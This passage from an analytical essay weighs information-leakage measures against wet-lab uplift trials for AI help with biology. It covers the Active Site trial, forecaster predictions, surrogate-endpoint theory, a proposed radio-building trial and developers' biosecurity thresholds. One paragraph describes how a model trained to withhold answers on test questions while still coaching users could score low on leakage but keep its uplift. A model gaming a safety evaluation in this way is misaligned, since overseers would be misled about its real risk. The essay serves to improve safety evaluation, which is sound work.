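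These numbers separate two of the factors in the mirror example. About 48 per cent of the people who requested materials ended up with a workable choice, and about 41 per cent of those carried it out successfully. If AI had led all 60 to a workable choice, and the same 41 per cent had carried it out successfully, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. The true gain would probably have been smaller, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Even so, a correct answer to one question might have helped this group more than weeks of access to the models did.

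Bits also describe the choice of pieces well. Each of the two products required two pieces, and seventeen pieces make 136 possible pairs, so someone with no idea which pair was right lacked about seven bits for each product. The models often gave the wrong answer. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, said that they would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A leakage test that included this question would have scored those answers near zero and predicted little help with cloning. The tests of biological knowledge on which the models did so well included other questions instead.

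This partly supports using bits as the measure. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, and a leakage figure for the choice of pieces would not have captured whatever stopped them. Some may have lacked skill, and others may have had bad advice about later steps. Judging whether AI misled people more than ordinary web pages did would also require the same count for the internet group, in which 14 people finished the task.

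Rodriguez and colleagues, of SecureBio and RAND, report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift. This reading suits SecureBio's earlier argument that AI can supply much of what people call tacit knowledge. Still, the notebook evidence is specific enough to be convincing about the 2025 trial.

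### How much could the trial have missed?

Hong and colleagues designed the trial to detect a rise from 18.8 to 40.4 per cent in the share of people finishing the core tasks. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a near doubling of success, from 6.6 to about 12 per cent (an odds ratio of 2). Even for an odds ratio of 3, the chance of detection was only 73 per cent.

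The participants may also have used the models badly. Everyone had four hours of general training in using AI before the trial, but 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image. A photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong, but people who uploaded more images didn't do better in cell culture, so it isn't clear that this mattered. Luca Righetti, another senior author, writes for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, that such trials measure a model's ability combined with people's ability to use it. He thinks they may understate how much models would help once people had months to learn to use them, or once others had built better tools around them.

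Other features of the trial made success easier than it would be for a real attacker. The laboratory was fully equipped, so participants never had to buy materials or set anything up. They also did the tasks separately and never had to combine the results. In the mirror example's terms, the trial fixed the materials factor at nearly 100 per cent. This probably raised success in both groups, but it could have raised or lowered the measured uplift, depending on how useful AI would have been for finding supplies.

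The rules also barred both groups from emailing experts, posting questions on forums, or studying the tasks outside the sessions. A real novice with only the internet could do all of these, which might narrow the gap between the groups. The study also lasted only eight weeks. People with AI succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, and with more time they might have finished some of the other tasks they had started, or the internet group might have caught up.

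These explanations are compatible. The evidence for wrong answers is the most direct, because it comes from what people did, and the trial's low statistical power can be calculated. The case that text can't teach skills is weaker than the headline result suggests, at least for the standard techniques tested, which many students learn. The trial provides little evidence about the rarer skills that weapons scientists describe.

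### Questions on a screen and work at the bench

AI helped novices much more with on-screen questions than with laboratory tasks. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, which used models from the same period, AI made novices more than five times as likely to answer a virology troubleshooting question correctly. The pooled estimate for laboratory tasks is 1.42 times.

Hong and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't involve physical skill. Besides struggling to ask the right question, as described earlier, a novice may not recognise a wrong answer. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who interviewed former weapons scientists, made the same point to Hindustan Times.

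Newer models still have trouble with some laboratory decisions. In *LabBench*, which is a different test from the LAB-Bench question set mentioned earlier, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real experiments and asked them to choose what to do next. The 20 tasks came from drug discovery and genomics, and each was marked on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory had decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 per cent of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 per cent.

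In LabBench, the agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. If that is right, someone who knows where to look can get a lot of knowledge out of a model by supplying a few bits, and a novice is least able to supply them. But LabBench tests agents working alone, and it counts the laboratory's own decision as the right answer, though that decision may sometimes have been wrong.

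### What forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. The group included 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions.

| Who predicted | All core tasks, internet only | All core tasks, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
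| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecasts imply a risk ratio of 2.25 and a difference of 15 percentage points. The forecasters clearly overestimated how many extra people would succeed, since the trial's interval for the difference runs from about −10 to 7 points. They may have been right about the risk ratio, because its interval runs up to 2.62. The virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated the novices most, though this could be partly chance because there were only 17 virologists.

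Learning the results only slightly changed the forecasters' opinions about danger. Their median estimate of the probability of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether accidental or deliberate, fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without, they raised their median to 0.7 per cent. They therefore associated a fivefold uplift in the laboratory with roughly double the risk. These are opinions about a rare event, but they show that people who take uplift trials seriously don't treat uplift as proportional to harm.

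### A smaller pilot, and trials of newer models

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports a much smaller study by researchers at Los Alamos. Ten employees with no laboratory experience spent about three days trying to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with AI completed the task and one without it did. If AI made no difference, a split at least this favourable to it would still happen about one time in four.

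After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper gives three of five for the internet group, but it describes only two successes, one on each attempt. Experts helped anyone who got stuck, so neither figure shows what people could have done alone.

The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound repeatedly gave people instructions to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to solve this, but people complained that its long, detailed answers slowed them down. The Los Alamos researchers recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can do without AI. But as the Active Site trial shows, if AI helps only modestly with such a task, almost nobody will succeed in either group, and researchers will learn very little about the size of the benefit.

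There seem to be no results yet from laboratory trials of novices using 2026 models. Hindustan Times reported that Active Site had scheduled a follow-up trial for later in 2026. Four new leading models appeared while the first trial was running, and METR proposes repeating such trials about every six months to check whether quicker tests still predict anything. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. That cost is within the range for building good benchmarks, which Righetti puts at $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

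After seeing the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected 7 per cent of people with AI to finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the study, and 11 per cent in a 2030 repeat. In a group of 77, 7 per cent is about five people, one more than in 2025. A study would need roughly 500 people in each group to reliably distinguish 11 per cent from the internet group's 6.6 per cent.

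## How could leakage measures be tested against task success?

A trial like Active Site's is far slower and more expensive than a leakage test. When an outcome is slow or expensive to measure, medical researchers sometimes use a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement that replaces it, such as blood pressure instead of heart attacks. In a test of AI answers, access to the AI would be the treatment, leakage the surrogate and task success the outcome.

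Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set out when researchers may make this substitution. A correlation between surrogate and outcome isn't enough. He wanted a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate to be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. For this to work, the treatment must change the surrogate, the surrogate must predict the outcome, and the surrogate must carry the whole effect of the treatment on the outcome. If the surrogate is a person's final belief in the correct answer, the last condition is

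P(success | belief, AI) = P(success | belief, no AI)

In words, people who end up equally sure of the right answer must succeed equally often, whether or not they used the AI.

Heart drugs provide a well-known example of a surrogate measure failing. People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial took patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. For two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives 63 deaths among 755 patients on a drug (8.3 per cent) and 26 among 743 on a placebo (3.5 per cent) after ten months on average, a risk ratio of about 2.4. The extra beats did predict death, and the drugs suppressed them, but the drugs also affected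 the risk of death in some other way that a heartbeat recording didn't reveal.

Less dramatic errors are common. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* reports that trials whose main outcome is a surrogate overestimate treatment benefits by more than 40 per cent.

### Help that bypasses the bits

Coaching an amateur in how to grind a telescope mirror fails the whole-effect condition in the same way as the heart drugs. The coaching doubles the amateur's chance of success without changing their belief in the right route, so two amateurs with the same belief have different chances depending on whether the AI coached them.

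Comparing only people's final beliefs can also miss the labour an AI saves. Suppose two people have six weeks to make a mirror. One learns the right method from an AI on the first day, and the other finds it after a month of searching. Both finish equally sure of the method, but the first had a month longer to practise.

The surrogate can also fail the requirement that it predict the outcome. If nobody can get the materials, nobody will succeed, even with complete knowledge of the route.

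Prentice's discussion of breast cancer screening shows why choosing better questions may not be enough. Researchers hoped to count diagnoses of advanced cancer instead of waiting for deaths. They had to define "advanced" broadly enough that women without the diagnosis would hardly ever die of breast cancer, but narrowly enough that screening made no further difference to the risk of death among women with it. A set of forbidden questions faces a similar conflict. If the questions are easy, people who can answer them still have much to gain from an AI. If they are very hard, some people will succeed at the task without being able to answer them, perhaps because an AI helped in another way.

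As one remedy, Prentice suggests adding measurements to the surrogate. A leakage test could add questions about troubleshooting, or record the hours of work an answer saves. He also stresses that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Blood pressure might serve for comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol. Likewise, bits might be a good way to compare two filters that hide the same facts, but a bad way to compare a text-only model with one that receives video of a novice at work.

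The whole-effect condition is hard to check. Comparing people with the same final belief in the two groups can mislead, because people who find the right answer without AI may also be more skilful, like the practised glassworkers described earlier. If the AI gives everyone in its group the answer, the people who know it there will be less skilful on average than those who found it without AI, which could hide a real benefit from coaching. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria "conceptually important but of limited usefulness in practice". A trial that randomly assigns different kinds of help avoids much of this difficulty.

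### Risk ratios in bits

The base-2 logarithm of a risk ratio expresses uplift in bits, the same unit as leakage. Since a yes-or-no reply can at most double the chance of success, multiplying that chance by r takes at least log₂ r bits. The table applies this to the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which gave a pooled estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42.

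| Result or limit | Factor | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the 95% interval | 0.74 | −0.43 |
| Pooled estimate | 1.42 | 0.51 |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 2.62 | 1.39 |
| Rise from 6.6% success to certainty | 15 | 3.9 |
| Limit for 1.4 million tokens | a number with about 7 million digits | about 23 million |

The last row uses the heaviest AI user in the trial, who exchanged 1.4 million tokens with the models, and assumes that each token was one of 100,000 possibilities. The limit on success therefore holds, but it is almost useless to a safety team. Without AI, 6.6 per cent of people finished the three core tasks. From that starting point, the limit reaches 100 per cent at about four bits, which is less than a single word can carry.

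The estimate of 0.51 bits is a minimum, and the models may have conveyed far more. They could have given all the bits about a choice to a novice who lacked the skill to act on them. The lower end of the interval is below zero, so the results are also compatible with the models having conveyed nothing useful.

Converting a risk ratio to bits by taking its logarithm gives the min-entropy leakage, which can be much larger than the mutual information. Suppose there are ten equally likely routes, and a hint names one of them but is right only 14.2 per cent of the time. Following the hint raises the chance of choosing correctly from 10 to 14.2 per cent, a factor of 1.42. The min-entropy leakage is 0.51 bits, but the mutual information is only about 0.013 bits. A company that kept average mutual information below 0.5 bits therefore could not be sure that uplift stayed below a factor of 1.42.

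The conversion also assumes that people already make the best use of what they know, that the AI doesn't give them new routes or greater skill, and that only success counts, regardless of the resources an attempt takes. Novices in a laboratory routinely fail to make the best use of what they know. An AI that reminded them to label their tubes might multiply their success by 1.42 without telling them anything new. For real people, then, 0.51 bits is the least information that could explain the result if the AI supplied only information.

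### A trial with radios

A trial could separate the kinds of help that an ordinary AI conversation combines. The design below is an original illustration, and its success rates are assumptions.

The participants are adults who have never soldered. Each has half a day to build a simple radio, a task that is harmless, quick and easy to judge. They see four circuit diagrams, only one of which works with the parts supplied. Each diagram needs its own circuit board, and a participant may take only one board, so the choice of circuit stays separate from the work of building it. Nobody may use a phone or the internet. This ban makes the trial a poor guide to real uplift, but the trial is meant to test how well bits predict success.

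Researchers randomly assign people to four groups. The first group learns which circuit is right. The second receives a long text about how radios work that doesn't favour any circuit. The third can ask an AI for troubleshooting help, but only after choosing a board. The fourth gets nothing.

| Help received | Bits about the circuit | P(right circuit) | P(working build) | P(success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
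| Nothing | 0 | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| The right circuit | 2 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Background text | 0 | 25% | 40% | 10% |
| Troubleshooting | 0 | 25% | 80% | 20% |

The second column shows the bits expected if people begin with no preference. To measure the actual number, researchers ask everyone to divide 100 points among the four diagrams at the start, and again just before choosing a board. The participants whom Zhang and colleagues asked about their confidence were badly overconfident, so it would help to pay people more for giving more points to the correct circuit, under a rule that rewards honest probabilities. If some readers can work out the right circuit from the background text, they will give it more points, and the text will score more than zero.

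A courier mixes the finished radios and takes them to a judge, who doesn't know which group each one came from and tests whether it receives a station. Participants will know what help they had, and no design can prevent that.

A defender of bits could fairly object that the trial's design guarantees the troubleshooting group a score of zero. The researchers should therefore also measure leakage on a wider set of questions, for example by asking everyone to identify the causes of ten common faults before and after the session. They must fix these questions and the scoring formula before the trial starts. Otherwise someone could look through the results and pick a variable about which the successful group happened to gain bits.

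Bits would pass the test if success rose in line with the beliefs people reported, and if troubleshooting raised success only as much as the wider leakage score predicted. The researchers could base that prediction on half the participants and check it on the rest. Bits would fail if troubleshooting doubled success while both leakage scores barely changed, or if people who learned the right circuit did no better than anyone else. The result could well be mixed, with bits predicting the benefit of naming the circuit but little of the benefit of troubleshooting. In that case a leakage figure would measure only the help that comes from naming the circuit, and a company would need another measure for troubleshooting.

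The number of participants needed depends mostly on the smallest difference that matters. With a two-sided test at the usual 5 per cent level, detecting a rise from 10 to 40 per cent with 80 per cent probability takes about 32 people per group. Detecting a rise from 10 to 20 per cent takes about 200 per group, or 800 across four groups. Groups of 200 would also let researchers estimate the effect of the background text to within about six percentage points, which is enough to rule out a large benefit but not a small one.

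The test uses an easy task because a harder one would need more participants. If only 6.6 per cent of people succeeded without help, as in Active Site's core tasks, detecting a risk ratio of 1.42 would take about 1,500 people in each group.

A fifth group could receive both the right circuit and troubleshooting. If their effects multiply, 80 per cent of that group would succeed. The same troubleshooting, which provides zero bits about the circuit, would then raise the success rate by 40 percentage points for people who know the right circuit and only 10 for people who don't.

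Results with radios wouldn't show how much a leak about biology would help someone. Researchers would have to repeat the trial with harmless laboratory tasks, because learning to handle cells may take much longer than learning to solder. A good result in one trial also wouldn't show that leakage ranks AI models correctly. Researchers would need several trials with different models to see whether the models that leak more also produce more uplift.

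### How developers word their thresholds

The leading developers define danger by what people could do with a model, not by an amount of information, so leakage has to be converted into those terms.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher threshold concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. The policy suggests there are hundreds of such people.

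The lower threshold is close to a statement about uplift, while the higher one is about capability, specifically whether the model can replace an expert. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that an earlier version of the higher threshold referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic called the change, made in May 2026, a clarification. Replacing an expert sounds more demanding than assisting a team, and it seems even harder to express in bits, because an expert contributes judgement throughout a project as well as answers to particular questions.

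The policy describes safeguards in terms of uplift. At the lower threshold, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that using or stealing the model won't make individuals and small teams "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm."

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. The company judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model crosses the lower threshold but not the higher one. Its card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes that model's "uplift of threat actors" as limited.

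OpenAI also compares people with and without help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the High threshold in the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) as requiring "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. Novices here are people with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI was still using the framework in August 2026, when it assessed a new model's cyber capabilities.

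The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly describes chemical and biological risk partly as lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses nearly the same phrase for cyberattacks. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an independent expert assessment backed by many governments, also discusses whether models could help novices develop biological weapons.

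OpenAI compares a novice using the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Trials usually give the comparison group today's internet without AI, which is closer to OpenAI's baseline. A new model could cross either company's threshold even if it added nothing to the models that anyone can now download. Using a past baseline is reasonable for judging how much danger AI has created in total. Researchers can calculate leakage against either baseline if they set the questioner's prior belief to match.

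None of these thresholds includes a number. "Significantly" and "meaningful" leave it open whether a risk ratio of 1.42 would be enough, so the company would still have to judge whether a threshold had been met, even if bits could be converted perfectly into success.

### Dividing the work

Leakage measures and trials could be used together for different tasks. A computer can apply a leakage measure to every answer a model gives and to everything one user has learned over many conversations, which no trial could do. A trial can estimate how much an attacker gains from having a particular question settled. That estimate would serve as a gain function based on what people managed to do instead of on an expert's guess.

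In Active Site's cloning task, for example, getting everyone to a workable plan would have raised success by up to about 22 percentage points, by the earlier estimate. Answering another question with the same number of possible answers might raise success by only one point, so a company with limited resources should protect the cloning plan much more carefully.

In the radio example, 40 per cent of people who have the right circuit manage to build it, so a conversation that raises someone's belief in the right circuit from 25 to 50 per cent adds 10 percentage points to their chance of success. A screening system could estimate this gain from each user's whole history and act when the gain passed a limit.

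The system would also need to recognise coaching, which may raise task success by 40 points for someone who already knows the circuit, even though it counts as zero bits of leakage. The simplest approach is probably to flag detailed troubleshooting in dangerous subjects and use trials to decide how strict to be. That would inconvenience honest scientists, who ask for the same help.

A company that trains its models to score well on a leakage test may weaken the link between the score and task success. Suppose a trial finds that leakage on fifty questions predicts uplift among ordinary models. The company then trains a new model to withhold the answers to those questions, but doesn't change how the model coaches users. The new model's leakage score falls close to zero, but uplift may fall much less. Prentice's warning about changing the treatment applies here. It would help to keep some questions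 secret from the people who train the model and to repeat the trial after a major change in safeguards.

### Are trials too slow?

A serious objection to relying on trials is that companies replace their models within months. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 and the one for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, about fourteen weeks later. Active Site published its results about six months after the laboratory work ended. The delay matters because companies tie safeguards to capabilities. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says the policy began with "if-then" commitments, under which a model that passed a certain level of capability would need stricter protection. To apply such a rule, the company needs to know whether the model has passed that level when it decides whether to release it.

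The objection is strong against using a trial to approve each model, but much weaker against using trials to find out what different kinds of help are worth. Three of the four groups in the radio trial wouldn't use an AI, so a new model wouldn't make their results on the value of knowing the right circuit out of date. Novices' manual skill doesn't improve with each model release either. Researchers could apply the values from an old trial to a new model's leakage scores within days.

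Automated tests don't always keep up with new models either. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the newest automated test for Anthropic's higher threshold seemed to be one introduced with Opus 4.8. Writing good test questions takes experts and time, just as running a trial does.

Researchers could also estimate how much future models might help by giving one group of novices an experienced adviser who answers questions by text. If this group did little better than novices without an adviser, a somewhat better chatbot would probably not help much either. If it did far better, a company would have an early warning of what text alone could achieve. A model could still help more than the adviser, because leading models already outscore virologists on written troubleshooting questions and can answer at any hour.

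Values from earlier trials are least reliable when a model offers a new kind of help, such as watching through a camera or operating laboratory equipment. A trial of written advice doesn't measure how useful these features are, and adding them might not change a leakage score at all. A company could run a new trial whenever it adds such a feature, and keep stricter safeguards in place until the results arrive.
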